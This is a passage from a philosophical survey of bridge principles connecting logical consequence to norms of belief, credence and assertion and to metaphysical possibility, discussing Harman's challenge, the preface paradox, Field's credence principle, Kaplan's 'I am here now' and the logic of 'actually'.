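| Narrow ought | fails | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Wide ought | passes | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| No disbelief | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Wide reason | passes | arguable | arguable | passes | fails | passes |

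Harman attacked the narrow ought. Widening its scope solves the detective's problem but none of the others. For example, the author of the aardvark book must still either believe that it contains no mistakes or give up one of her claims. Under the no-disbelief principle, nobody has to fill their mind with trivia, but the author is still at fault, and so is anyone who disbelieves something whose proof nobody has found. With wide reason, the author's evidence of her own fallibility can outweigh her reason to believe that the whole book is true. But strong enough evidence could equally excuse the detective for believing both premises and disbelieving the conclusion, which violates strictness. It is also debatable whether anyone has even a slight reason to believe that Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard.

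MacFarlane settled on both wide reason and no disbelief. Wide reason accounts for what is wrong with logical obtuseness, and no disbelief accounts for strictness. Together they still condemn the writer in the preface paradox. None of the eighteen principles passes both the strictness test and the preface test, because strictness requires an "ought" and the preface requires something weaker.

Remote theorems are also a problem for the principle, and the natural remedy is to restrict it to consequences that the reasoner recognizes. But MacFarlane objected that the less people knew about logic, the freer they would then be to believe whatever they like. People study logic to find out how they already ought to revise their beliefs, not just how they will have to revise them once they have learned some logic. On the other hand, it is hard to fault everyone who has missed a consequence. Field gives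 the example of mathematicians who believed that no continuous curve could pass through every point of a square. This was inconsistent with their other beliefs about sets, but it was reasonable until Giuseppe Peano constructed such a curve.

Field looks for a position in between by applying his principles to obvious consequences, whether or not the reasoner has noticed them. A long proof made of obvious steps then does not oblige the reasoner to believe its conclusion. At most, the reasoner is obliged to take the first step, and only after taking it is obliged to take the second, and so on. Most hard proofs do not create even this chain of obligations, because a reasoner who accepts a general claim still has to think of the particular instance the proof needs. For this reason, Russell's refutation of the idea that every condition determines a set went unnoticed for years, although it is only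 a few lines long. Field accepts that there is no general answer to what counts as obvious. He thinks it depends on who is being assessed and who is assessing them.

### Guiding, evaluating and blaming

Steinberger argues that some of these tests conflict because philosophers have been asking several questions at once. He illustrates this with the moral principle that one ought to do whatever will produce the most happiness. Suppose someone lends a bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and the friend dies in an accident on the way to work. By this principle, the loan was wrong. But the lender could not have used the principle to decide what to do, and nobody should blame the lender.

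Steinberger therefore distinguishes three functions of norms. Directives guide people deciding what to do or believe. Evaluations set the standard for whether an act or belief is correct, whether or not anyone can tell at the time. Appraisals are the basis for praise and blame. In the bicycle example, the evaluation of the act is negative, but the appraisal of the lender is positive.

A directive has to be usable, so the problem of remote theorems counts against any directive that depends on consequences the reasoner cannot recognize. Steinberger suggests that logical directives should start from what follows "in one's best estimation". An evaluation can be arbitrarily demanding, so MacFarlane's complaint about ignorance applies to evaluations but not to directives. Appraisals vary with the setting. For example, a teacher may fault a student for missing a step that the course has covered,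 but not for missing one that it hasn't.

Steinberger argues that MacFarlane and Field did not answer Harman's challenge, because Harman wanted directives and they offered something else. Evaluations may still be enough to explain what rival logicians disagree about, since two logicians can disagree about whether the detective's beliefs are in order even if neither can give her usable advice.

The distinction also helps with a puzzle Field raises about disputes over logic. Suppose classical logic is correct, but Bob has made a strong case for a weaker logic, and nobody has answered it. Bob usually reasons by the weaker logic and occasionally slips into classical reasoning. If the correct logic determines how people ought to reason, Bob reasons as he ought to only when he slips. If people ought to reason by the logic they accept, anyone who accepts a mistaken logic is exempt from the requirements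 of the correct one. Field accepts both kinds of assessment, and thinks people evaluate others mainly by the norms they themselves accept and secondarily by the other person's. In Steinberger's terms, a classical logician can give Bob's beliefs a poor evaluation and still give Bob a good appraisal.

The conflict between strictness and the preface remains, because Steinberger thinks that both apply to directives. He proposes that strictness applies where a person is dealing with a few beliefs and their manageable consequences, and the preface where there are very many. Evershed has counterexamples in both directions. Someone may believe that 1 is less than 2, that 2 is less than 3, and so on up to 10,000. On learning that "less than" is transitive, they ought to believe that 1 is less than 10,000, although the argument has thousands of premises. A few beliefs can also be as troublesome as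 the many in the preface case. Many people find it compelling that they know they are reading, that they do not know that they are not brains in vats, and that anyone who knows the first thing must know the second. These claims are inconsistent, and it is hard to say which to give up.

### Reasoning from premises that do not support the conclusion

In *Double Trouble for Logical Pluralists*, Evershed (2021) concludes that nobody can yet meet Harman's challenge by starting from valid arguments, and turns to invalid ones. Evershed compares two characters. Suky believes that the cat is on the mat and that the dog is on the log, but declines to form a view on whether both are true. Max wonders how the playwright Aeschylus died. He believes that Aeschylus is dead, and that if an eagle dropped a tortoise on Aeschylus's head, then Aeschylus is dead. He concludes that an eagle dropped a tortoise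 on Aeschylus's head. Max is affirming the consequent, or inferring A from "if A then B" and B.

Suky's mistake is her combination of beliefs, however she came to have them. Max's beliefs are all true if the traditional story about Aeschylus is true. His mistake is how he reached one of them, and none of MacFarlane's eighteen principles covers it. The principles concern only which beliefs go together, and when neither C nor not-C follows from the premises, it is consistent to believe the premises along with either one.

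Evershed's invalidity bridge principle therefore concerns methods of forming beliefs. If C does not follow logically from certain premises, one ought not to form the belief that C by deduction from them, but the principle does not forbid reaching C in another way. For example, "The sun has risen every morning so far" does not entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, but it is good evidence that it will, so someone may infer this by induction.

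The principle forbids invalid deduction, so it only makes sense if "deduction" covers invalid inferences as well as valid ones. Otherwise it would forbid something impossible. Evershed argues that this wider use is also the more natural one. In his example, Ruth is an impeccable logician and Jacques is hopeless at logic. If Jacques's invalid inferences did not count as deductions, his deductions would be as reliable as hers.

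Steinberger has suggested another way to leave room for induction, which is to apply the principle only where a person has no independent reason to believe the conclusion. Evershed replies that this version fails to rule out some bad reasoning. Suppose someone infers that Hypatia was a woman from the premises that she was mortal and that if she was a woman, she was mortal. Historical evidence gives this person ample independent reason to believe the conclusion, so the principle does not apply, but the inference is still bad.

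Most of Harman's cases do not arise for principles of this kind. The principles do not require anyone to add a belief, keep a belief or believe that a whole book is true, so clutter and the preface paradox raise no problem for them. Evershed formulates one version for each of Steinberger's roles. The evaluation applies when an argument is invalid, the directive when it is invalid in the reasoner's best estimation, and the appraisal when the reasoner ought to recognize it as invalid.

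A worry remains about ordinary inferences that are not valid by their form. From "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Cat", anyone would deduce that Ann is taller than Cat, but only the meaning of "taller" guarantees the step. Evershed answers that people who reason this way rely on an unstated premise about tallness, which makes the argument valid when added. The same answer would have to cover the step from "mother's brother's son" to "cousin", where it is less plausible that everyone who makes the inference has a general premise in mind. The alternative is to apply the principle to the wider notion of validity that covers such steps.

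Invalidity principles make a dispute over logic matter more. Without them, a logician who rejects disjunctive syllogism need only hold that, as far as logic goes, the detective may believe the premises and withhold belief in the gardener's guilt. With them, the logician has to hold that the detective ought not to deduce the gardener's guilt at all, although a classical logician would recommend the deduction. Evershed uses this contrast in an argument against pluralism.

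### Degrees of belief

Another response to the preface paradox is to replace full belief with credence. The author can then be very confident, though not certain, of each claim in her book and still be confident that at least one of them is wrong.

One might then say that if an argument is obviously valid, one's credence in its conclusion should be at least as high as one's credence that all its premises are true together. Field thinks that this is too weak. Applied to the inference from A and B to "A and B", it requires only that one's credence in "A and B" be at least as high as itself. It also places no requirement on people who have credences in the separate premises but have never considered them together. Field proposes this instead. If A1 to An together obviously entail B, then

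credence in B ≥ (credence in A1 + ... + credence in An) − (n − 1).

Field's formula is easier to follow in terms of doubt, where a person's doubt about a claim is 1 minus their credence in it. The principle is then that doubt about the conclusion should not exceed the sum of the doubts about the premises. With one premise, credence in the conclusion should be at least as high as credence in the premise. With no premises, the conclusion is an obvious logical truth and should have credence 1. If all the premises have credence 1, so should the conclusion, which is the constraint on full belief that the detective faces.

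The principle is a theorem of classical probability theory. The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' individual probabilities of being false. It equals the sum when no two premises can be false together. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them are true is higher than one minus the sum, as the last column of the table shows.

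| Premises | Credence in each | Lowest credence allowed in the conclusion | Probability that all are true, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If someone has credence 0.95 in each of ten premises, her credence in the conclusion should be at least 9.5 − 9 = 0.5. If the aardvark book contains a hundred claims and the author has credence 0.99 in each, her minimum credence that they are all true is 99 − 99 = 0, so the principle allows her to be certain that the book contains a mistake. If she treats the claims as independent, her credence that it contains one should be about 0.63. The principle constrains the detective more because she has only two premises. If her credence in each is 0.95, her credence that the gardener did it should be at least 0.9.

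This also explains Evershed's example of the numbers, which Steinberger's division between few and many premises could not. The reasoner has no doubt about any of the 9,999 premises, so there is no doubt to add up. If the reasoner had a doubt of 0.0001 about each, the bound would fall to 0.0001. The bound depends on the total doubt, and the number of premises matters only because small doubts add up.

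The puzzle about brains in vats is harder to resolve. Someone might have credence 0.9 that they do not know they are not a brain in a vat, and credence 0.9 that if they knew they were reading, they would know they are not a brain in a vat. They should then have credence of at least 0.8 that they do not know they are reading. Few people have so little confidence that they know they are reading, so they have to become less confident of at least one of the three claims. That seems right, since the claims are inconsistent, but it does not settle which one to doubt.

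Harman would not accept any of this as an answer to his challenge. He thinks that people do not normally reason with degrees of confidence, because doing so is too complicated for them. Field agrees that nobody has a precise credence in every sentence. He points out that a computer could not calculate such credences either, because any computable assignment that gives every classical logical truth the value 1 also gives 1 to something that contradicts a very weak theory of arithmetic. So he formulates his principle as a rule for limiting credences when a question comes up. Someone with credence 0.5 that a coin will land heads need not have any particular credence that it will land heads or it will snow, but should not have one below 0.5. The rule is still rather demanding as a directive, but it works well as a way of evaluating people's credences.

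Field prefers to say what it is to use a logic. People use a logic if they normally impose these limits when its simple inferences come to their attention. To say that someone ought to do so is then to evaluate them by a logic one approves of, and Field does not think there are further facts about what people really ought to believe. Readers who believe there are such facts can still accept his principle.

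The credence principle does not favour any particular logic, which makes it useful for locating disagreements. Classical logicians accept excluded middle, so they hold that credence in "A or not-A" should be 1, even if A is the liar sentence or another sentence that people doubt is either true or false. If credence in a disjunction should also not exceed the sum of the credences in its parts, then credences in A and in not-A should add up to at least 1. A classical logician who has no idea whether A is true can have credence 0.5 in each, but not 0.1 in each.

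Someone who rejects excluded middle for A can have credence 0.1 in A and 0.1 in not-A, or even 0 in both. An undecided classical logician, by contrast, thinks that one of the two must be right and divides their confidence between them. These two people can agree on the truth tables, on what follows in K3 and on how to use the word "credence", and still disagree about whether it is acceptable to have so little confidence in both A and not-A. Defenders of LP differ from the classical logician in the other direction, since without explosion nothing in Field's principle prevents the two credences from adding up to more than 1.

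Credences in A and not-A that sum to less than 1 are a sign of a disagreement about logic only between people who agree about how credence in a disjunction relates to credence in its parts. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalization of probability theory, degrees of belief measure how far the evidence supports a claim. A person with hardly any evidence about A can then have credence 1 in "A or not-A" and 0.1 in each of A and not-A, without rejecting any classical law. If people disagree about how these credences relate, a disagreement about logic would show up in their credences in "A or not-A" itself.

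### Assertion and denial

Greg Restall has proposed connecting logical consequence to speech instead of credence. On his account, if an argument is valid, then asserting its premises while denying its conclusion is out of bounds. Denying A is a speech act that need not amount to asserting not-A. A defender of truth-value gaps can deny both the liar sentence and its negation, much as someone can have a credence near 0 in both.

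Restall applies this to arguments with several conclusions. If such an argument is valid, it is out of bounds to assert all the premises and deny all the conclusions. Excluded middle then corresponds to an argument with no premises and two conclusions, A and not-A. If it is valid, nobody can coherently deny both. Defenders of truth-value gaps think that some people do so coherently, and for good reason, when they discuss the liar sentence. The dispute is then about what people can coherently assert and deny in a conversation, and it can be stated without measuring anyone's confidence.

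Like the no-disbelief principle, Restall's proposal only rules out a combination, so nobody has to assert trivial consequences, and a speaker in difficulty can take back a premise. But the writer of the aardvark book asserts each of her claims and then denies in the preface that they are all true, which is out of bounds if the inference from A and B to "A and B" is valid. A defender of the proposal has to accept that result or argue that an admission of fallibility is not a denial. Field's version, in which doubts about the premises add up, deals with the preface more naturally. Restall's suits the view, which Steinberger reports from several philosophers, that logic primarily governs public activities such as assertion and debate, and private reasoning only secondarily.

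### Deriving the principles

So far, the method has been to formulate bridge principles and test them against cases. In *Bridge Principles and Epistemic Norms*, Claire Field and Jacinto (2022) object that the tests reflect competing views about how people should manage their beliefs, so we can't use them to choose a principle until we settle which view is right. They start instead from general norms for belief and work out which bridge principles follow.

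Their norms are evaluations that describe what a person's beliefs would be like in an ideal situation, whether or not the person could reach it. Similarly, the standard for a triple axel in figure skating does not change when a skater is out of shape or has forgotten her skates.

One norm is that one ought to believe only what is true. Suppose that C follows logically from some premises, and consider any ideal situation in which a person believes them. The premises are true there, because everything the person believes is true. Ideal situations are logically possible, so C is also true. The person therefore does not disbelieve C, since that would be a mistake. This is the no-disbelief principle, and it also follows from the stronger norm that one ought to believe only what one knows.

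To derive the wide ought, Field and Jacinto add a norm they call immodesty, on which one ought to believe whatever is true in every ideal situation. In an ideal situation, people's senses work properly and nothing is deceiving them, so by this norm they also believe that this is so. Suppose Eliza is looking at a red wall in good light. If she leaves open that John has been playing tricks with the lighting, this undermines her reason to believe that the wall is red, and her beliefs are less than ideal even though John has done nothing. An ideally placed Eliza therefore leaves open only ideal situations. If she believes the premises, they are true in every situation she leaves open. All of these situations are logically possible, so C is true in them too, which on Field and Jacinto's model means that she believes C.

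This result implies that, ideally, people ought to believe every logical truth, including those with impossibly long proofs. Field and Jacinto reply that an evaluation can't be faulted for demanding too much, and that anyone who rejects the bridge principle has to reject a norm from which it follows. Immodesty is easier to reject than the norm that beliefs ought to be true, because Immodesty is their own proposal and has been discussed little, while many philosophers already accept the truth norm.

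On this approach, the preface is no longer a counterexample. Either one of the author's claims about aardvarks is false, or her belief that the book contains a mistake is false. She therefore has a false belief and falls short of the ideal, although she has managed her beliefs well and nobody should blame her. The derivation leaves open what she should do about it, the question Harman thought a theory of reasoning should answer.

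Field and Jacinto carry out these derivations in a formal language without "and", "or", "not" or "if", so that people who disagree about the logic of those words can still agree about how consequence bears on belief. The language is less neutral about consequence itself, which they represent by an operator for logical necessity. Their derivation assumes that the conclusion C is true in every logically possible situation in which the premises are true. Hartry Field rejects that assumption for sentences such as Curry's K, so he could not justify his credence principle in this way for every sentence. He accepts it for ordinary sentences, and for those the norm that beliefs should be true is enough to support the requirement not to disbelieve what follows from one's beliefs.

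## From consequence to metaphysical possibility

If the gardener's guilt follows from the detective's premises, this limits more than what she should believe. It also seems to limit how things could have been. The butler or the gardener did it, the butler did not, and the gardener did not either: the world could not have been that way, whether or not anyone had investigated the crime. A modal bridge principle makes this connection between logical consequence and metaphysical possibility. It has two common forms:

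- **Necessity form:** if B follows logically from A, then necessarily, if A then B.
- **Impossibility form:** if B follows logically from A, then it is impossible that A is true and B is false.

A logical truth follows without any premises, so by the first form it is true, and by the second it could not have been false.

### Where the two forms differ

For a classical logician, the two forms are equivalent. If A cannot be true while B is false, then B is not false in any possible situation where A is true, so B is true there. The last step assumes that whatever is not false is true, which an intuitionist does not accept.

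Field's objection to the word "necessary" relied on the fact that a contradiction follows from supposing that an instance of "A or not-A" fails. Intuitionists accept this, so they agree that no instance of excluded middle could be false, but they do not assert that every instance must be true. So when a classical logician calls excluded middle a logical truth, an intuitionist accepts what the impossibility form implies but rejects what the necessity form implies.

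The agreement goes well beyond excluded middle. In 1929 Valery Glivenko proved that, in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", intuitionistic logic refutes every sentence classical logic refutes. If B follows classically from A, classical logic refutes "A and not-B", so intuitionistic logic refutes it too. If the dispute between the two logics were only about which combinations are impossible, there would be no dispute in this part of logic.

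Some intuitionists go further and deny the general law that every state of affairs either obtains or does not obtain. As Williamson (2022) explains in *Is Logic about Validity?*, they reason that a proof of the law would provide a method for answering every yes-or-no question, which is absurd. They cannot name an exception, since any exception would be contradictory, but intuitionistic logic allows them to deny a general claim without being committed to a counterexample. Williamson, a classical logician, thinks they are wrong but finds their denial intelligible.

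The wording of the impossibility form also matters for K3. Someone who thinks the liar is neither true nor false thinks the same of "the liar is true or it is not". They can agree that this sentence could not be false, but not that it could not be untrue. Replacing "false" with "untrue" therefore revives the K3 dispute. It makes no difference to the intuitionist, who thinks it is contradictory to suppose that "A or not-A" is untrue, just as it is to suppose that it is false.

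With either wording, some disputes about logic don't correspond to disputes about possibility. Restall thinks that all possible worlds are consistent, so he agrees with classical logicians that A and not-A could not both be true. So A and not-A could not both be true while B is false. Relevant logicians who reject explosion only because its premises are irrelevant to its conclusion can agree. They disagree with classical logicians about whether this impossibility is enough for B to follow.

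### Necessities that are not logical

Most logicians agree that an argument can be logically invalid even if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for Venus, seen as the evening star and as the morning star. Since Venus could not have been a different thing from itself, many philosophers follow Saul Kripke in holding that Hesperus had to be Phosphorus. If they are right, "Hesperus is cloudy" cannot be true while "Phosphorus is cloudy" is false. But the inference from the first to the second has the form "a is F, so b is F", which also leads from the true sentence "Venus is cloudy" to the false sentence "Mercury is cloudy". The inference is logically valid only with the added premise that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

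Nothing could be red without being coloured. But in first-order logic, the inference from "this is red" to "this is coloured" becomes "Ra, so Ca", which is invalid because R and C could stand for any two properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a monist could argue that the fault lies in the translation, which drops the meanings of the words. On this view, someone who wants only the truth about logical consequence should never ignore what a word means, and should take a case to be a complete possible world in which every word keeps its ordinary meaning. The inference from red to coloured is then valid, and Beall and Restall's several readings of "case" are useful approximations to one correct account.

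*Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) also defends the view that consequence is not formal, using the example of a pencil and its colour. It presents this as a return to how everyone thought of consequence before the twentieth century, when logicians began to define it by reinterpreting sentences. Frege's work may support the non-formal view. In *Why Is a Valid Inference a Good Inference?*, Dogramaci (2015) reports a reading on which Frege held that logical relations hold between thoughts (the contents of sentences), whereas Hilbert held that they hold between uninterpreted sentences.

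Williamson doubts that there is an older idea of logical consequence to return to. Ordinary people would count the step from "this is scarlet" to "this is red" as good reasoning and have never needed a stricter standard. The formal standard belongs to logicians, who may draw whatever distinctions they find fruitful.

If consequence need not be formal and possible worlds are the only test, then the steps from "this is water" to "this is H2O" and from "this is Hesperus" to "this is Phosphorus" are also valid. Dogramaci is willing to accept this and treats such steps like any other remote consequence that a reasoner may be unable to recognize. Anyone who wants to count the step to "coloured" as valid but not the step to "H2O" has to appeal to meaning as well as possibility, and Quine argued that there is no clear line between truths of meaning and other truths. On the usual view, the modal principle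 holds in only one direction, so two people can agree about everything that is possible and still disagree about what follows logically.

### "I am here now"

The principle also has apparent counterexamples. The best known comes from David Kaplan's work on demonstratives, his name for words such as "I", "here" and "now", which pick out different things depending on who uses them, where and when. In *On the Logic of Demonstratives*, Kaplan (1979) considers the sentence "I am here now". Anyone who understands it knows that nobody can utter it falsely. Yet what Kaplan would say by uttering it could have been false, because he could have been somewhere else, such as in his garden.

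Earlier logicians evaluated such sentences at an index, which is a list of a possible world, a person, a place and a time, and counted a sentence as logically true if it was true at every index. "I am here now" fails this test because some indices combine a person with a place where that person is not, so it is no more logically true than "David Kaplan is in Los Angeles on April 21, 1973". Excluding those indices makes it logically true, but then "necessarily, I am here now" is also true at every remaining index, even though it is false.

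Kaplan traces the trouble to a confusion between two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence is what someone states by using it on a particular occasion. Two people who say "I was insulted yesterday" state different things, and so does one person who says it on two different days. The character of a sentence is the rule that fixes its content on each occasion. For "I", the rule is roughly that the word refers to the speaker.

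A sentence is then logically true if, in every context, its content is true in the world of that context. Its content in a given context is necessary if it is true in every world. "I am here now" is logically true, but its content is rarely, if ever, necessary. Kaplan's formal system guarantees its logical truth by admitting only contexts whose speaker, or "agent", is at the context's place at the context's time. According to the encyclopedia article *Kaplan, David (1933–)*, "I exist" is another sentence of this kind.

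### "Actually"

*Logical and Analytic Truths That Are Not Necessary* (Zalta 1988) gives simpler examples that use a word for the actual world instead of "I" or "here". In "the weather could have been nicer than it actually is", the word "actually" refers to the real situation, not the imagined one. Logicians usually treat "actually A" as true in every possible world if A is true in the actual world. If it is raining in the actual world, for example, "it is actually raining" is true even in a possible world where it is dry.

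| World | It is raining | It is actually raining | If it is actually raining, it is raining |
|---|---|---|---|
| actual world | true | true | true |
| dry world | false | true | **false** |

The conditional in the last column is true but could have been false. Whether it is a logical truth depends on the definition of validity. A model for this language contains a set of worlds, one of which represents the actual world. A sentence is real-world valid if it is true at the actual world of every model, and generally valid if it is true at every world of every model. The conditional is real-world valid because its two halves always agree at the actual world, but it is not generally valid because it is false at the dry world. The inference from "it is actually raining" to "it is raining" is also valid on the real-world definition. At the dry world its premise is true and its conclusion is false,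 which contradicts both forms of the modal principle.

Zalta prefers the real-world definition of logical truth. In *Actuality, Necessity, and Logical Truth*, William Hanson defended the general definition, and with it the traditional view that all logical truths are necessary. On the general definition, a logical truth is true at every world, so putting "necessarily" in front of it produces another logical truth. Michael Nelson and Zalta answered Hanson, and he replied in *Logical truth in modal languages* (2014). In *Modal Validity and the Dispensability of the Actuality Operator*, Morato thinks neither definition is a mistake and that they express two substantive ways of conceiving modal truth.

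The two definitions suit different uses of the inference. Someone who learns that it is actually raining can safely conclude that it is raining, but someone working out what would have happened on a dry day cannot, because "it is actually raining" stays true under that supposition.

### Ways to keep the principle

The example assumes that if it is actually raining, then it is necessary that it is actually raining. Glazier rejects this assumption in *The Contingency of Actuality*. Glazier considers Horatio, who was poor yesterday and is rich today, and argues that it used to be the case that Horatio is actually poor, and that whatever has been the case must be possible. So it could have been the case that Horatio is actually poor, even though he is actually rich.

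One might object that "actually" always refers to the present, even after "it used to be the case that". Glazier replies that when dinosaurs were alive, there could have been fewer of them than there actually were. That would be false if "actually" referred to the present, because there are no dinosaurs now and there can't be fewer than zero.

This does not rescue the modal principle. Glazier thinks that a tomato that is actually red could have been another colour while still being actually red. The premise "the tomato is actually red" could therefore have been true while "the tomato is red" was false. To remove the counterexample, one would have to hold, as Davis does, that "A if and only if actually A" is necessary, which Glazier denies.

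Another way to keep the principle is to change the kind of necessity in it. Two-dimensionalists distinguish between considering a possible world as a way things could have been and considering it as the actual world. If one considers the dry world as actual, it is not actually raining there, and the conditional in the table is true. The revised principle could then be that if B follows from A, "if A then B" is true whichever world one considers as actual.

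But Glazier and Krämer (2024) point out in *The Logic of Contingent Actuality* that two-dimensionalists do not take this to be metaphysical necessity. It also gives the wrong result for the comparison that "actually" is normally used to make. In each world considered as actual, the weather is as nice as it actually is, so it could never have been nicer. The amended principle is about how things might turn out, and no longer about how they could have been.

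Kaplan's distinction suggests a third reply. He holds that characters can be true by virtue of meaning and that contents, or propositions, can be necessary. If logical consequence holds between propositions, "I am here now" is no longer a counterexample. When Kaplan says it, he states that a certain man is in a certain place at a certain time, and no logic guarantees that. The same reply applies to counterexamples that use "actually".

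This reply makes it harder to say why logic is formal. If a name contributes only its bearer to a proposition, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses the same proposition as "Hesperus is Hesperus", so either both are logical truths, including one that astronomers had to discover, or neither is. Clarke-Doane adds in *What is Logical Monism?* that it is fairly clear what it means for a theory's axioms to be consistent, since one can ask whether they have a model, but much less clear what it means for the proposition they express to be consistent. People who disagree about consistency may also disagree about what propositions are.

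The most modest reply is to restrict the principle to sentences without words like "I", "now" and "actually". As Kaplan notes, a sentence without these words has the same content in every context, so the two kinds of meaning cannot diverge. Field's doubts about truth-preservation require a further exception for sentences such as Curry's K.

The restricted principle still covers much of the dispute between intuitionists and classical logicians, because that dispute is about ordinary mathematical sentences. It is less helpful with K3 and LP. If someone thinks only liar sentences are gaps or gluts, and the principle does not apply to those sentences, then the principle implies nothing about the cases in dispute. Principles about credence, like Field's, do apply to liar sentences.

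### Why truth in other worlds should matter

Even if the modal principle is true, it is not obvious why anyone should care about it. Dogramaci raises this question about someone who believes that LA lost and that if LA lost, NY won, and who infers that NY won. It helps that the inference actually preserves truth, because people act on their beliefs and true beliefs help them get what they want. Preserving truth is useful even when a premise is false, because someone who notices that the conclusion is false can work back to the mistake. But a valid inference preserves truth in all cases, and Dogramaci asks what the other cases add, since one could also add endless facts that don't matter, such as facts about the multiples of the number of seconds the inference took.

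He thinks the cases add nothing if they are interpretations of the sentences. People know what they mean by "LA lost", so they do not need to be sure they would still have avoided error if the sentence had meant that pigs fly.

If the cases are possible worlds, Edward Craig partly explains why reasoners benefit from inferences that preserve truth in worlds other than the actual one. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain tomorrow needs beliefs that will be true either way, and so benefits from inferences that preserve truth in both possible futures. But this covers only worlds that might be actual as far as the reasoner knows. There is no benefit in preserving truth in worlds where donkeys talk or, if the reasoner knows today is sunny, in worlds where it is raining today. Some theorists hold that nobody should give a possible world a probability of zero. Dogramaci finds this implausible,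 and adds that even if it were true, the benefit would shrink rapidly as the worlds became less likely.

He concludes that truth-preservation in every possible world does not explain what is good about a valid inference. He thinks a definition defended by Quine does better. On that definition, an argument is valid if no replacement of its non-logical words gives it actually true premises and an actually false conclusion.

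Quine's definition does not involve how things could have been, and this is also its weakness. Clarke-Doane cites Williamson's earlier observation that people expect to be able to rely on logic under counterfactual suppositions. A detective who knows that the butler was at home may still ask what would have followed if he had been abroad. Dogramaci discusses a similar idea about scientists, who work out what they would have observed if a hypothesis had been true and reject the hypothesis if they observed something else. He sets the idea aside because it depends on a controversial account of how people know such conditionals. On that account, reasoning would need to preserve truth only in the worlds where the hypothesis is true that are most like the actual world. But people can suppose almost anything and do not know in advance what they will need to suppose, so they have a reason to want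 logic to hold in remote worlds that they have no need to plan for.

But people can reason by a logic's principles without accepting that logic. In an earlier draft, Clarke-Doane mentions someone who thinks that the classical principles hold in all nearby worlds, much as laws of nature do, but are not valid. This person could use excluded middle in science and everyday life and still agree with an intuitionist that it is not a logical truth.

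### Logic as the study of the most general truths

Williamson thinks that logical truths matter for what we can learn from them about the world, whether or not they help anyone reason. He starts from Tarski's 1936 definition, on which a sentence is logically true if replacing each non-logical word with a variable of the same type gives a result that is true for all values of the variables. "It is raining or it is not raining" is therefore a logical truth if and only if every state of affairs either obtains or does not obtain. Williamson regards this as a law about the world, no more about arguments or sentences than a law of physics is. If he is right, someone who accepts excluded middle and someone who denies it disagree about how things are, and they can do so without using the word "valid".

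This account does not require logical truths to be necessary. "There are at least two things" contains no non-logical words if "there are" and identity count as logical, so there is nothing to replace, and the sentence is logically true because it is true. Many philosophers object that there might have been fewer than two things. Williamson replies that if set theory is necessary, there had to be at least two, the empty set and the set that contains only it. He also asks where a requirement of necessity would come from, since Tarski's definition works without one.

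This account does not require logical truths to be necessary, but logic can still study necessity. If "necessarily" counts as a logical word, then either "necessarily everything is necessarily something" or its negation is a logical truth, depending on which is true. In effect, the first means that whatever there is could not have failed to be something. Counting "always" and "sometimes" as logical words gives a logic of time. Like Field, Williamson sees no need for a general criterion of which words are logical, and lets the choice depend on what one wants to study.

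Williamson also thinks that logicians should choose between theories as natural scientists do. A good theory fits what people already know, is simple, and answers many questions. Einstein's special theory of relativity is far more informative than the claim that it is wrong somewhere, and Williamson considers excluded middle far more informative than its denial. This counts in favour of classical logic only if excluded middle fits the evidence. An inconsistent theory answers every question both ways, and Williamson rejects such theories because they conflict with everything we know.

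Williamson's account works better for logical truths than for arguments with premises. Validity and logical truth match only if the conditional from a valid argument's premises to its conclusion is always a logical truth, and he acknowledges that some logics have no conditional of this kind. K3 has no logical truths, since any sentence built with "and", "or" and "not" is a gap when all its parts are gaps. LP has the same logical truths as classical logic, provided that "if A then B" means "not-A or B". Defenders of LP and classical logicians can therefore accept the same general laws and still disagree about explosion. They disagree about whether some state of affairs both obtains and does not obtain. That is also a general question about the world, but comparing each side's logical truths would not reveal the disagreement.

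### Many kinds of possibility

One can also use possibility to explain what it means for a logic to be correct. The encyclopedia article *Modality, Philosophy and Metaphysics of* treats disputes over which logical system is correct as disputes over what the logical necessities are. The question of whether only one system is correct then becomes whether there is only one set of logical necessities. This helps only if questions about necessity are clearer than questions about logic. Clarke-Doane argues that they are no clearer, and thinks monism is defensible only as an attitude, not as a factual claim.

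He considers the proposal that the correct logic is the one with the most inclusive notion of possibility, so that whatever could have been the case in any sense is also possible according to that logic. Bob Hale, following Ian McFetridge, argued that nothing logically impossible is possible in any other sense. Suppose that B follows logically from A, and that in some sense it could have been that A and not-B. Then:

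1. B follows logically from "A and not-B", because it follows from A.
2. Not-B also follows logically from "A and not-B".
3. So the contradiction "B and not-B" follows logically from "A and not-B".
4. Whatever follows logically from something possible is possible in the same sense, so "B and not-B" is possible in that sense.
5. No contradiction is possible in any sense, so it could not have been that A and not-B.

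This is an argument for the impossibility form of the modal principle, for every kind of possibility. An intuitionist can accept each line, but deriving the necessity form from the impossibility form requires the classical step from "not false" to "true".

Clarke-Doane rejects lines 4 and 5. Hale defended line 5 by claiming that a contradiction could not be true in any reasonable sense of "possible". Clarke-Doane replies that settling which senses are reasonable is no easier than settling which logic is correct. You could have had different parents in some of the many senses of "could have been", but not in others. Even a classical logician can use LP to reason about a situation in which Frege's Basic Law V is true, although that law leads to a contradiction in classical logic.

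Hale defended line 4 by arguing that without it there would be no way to test claims about what is possible. Clarke-Doane answers that each kind of possibility may have its own logic, which one can use to test claims about that kind.

The example of "actually" is a more direct objection to line 4, since it does not require taking contradictions seriously. Suppose that "it is raining" follows logically from "it is actually raining". Then a contradiction follows from "it is actually raining and it is not raining". But that sentence is true in the dry world in the table, so it is metaphysically possible, whereas no contradiction is possible. Anyone who accepts real-world validity therefore has to reject line 4, so Hale's argument cannot be used against Kaplan and Zalta.

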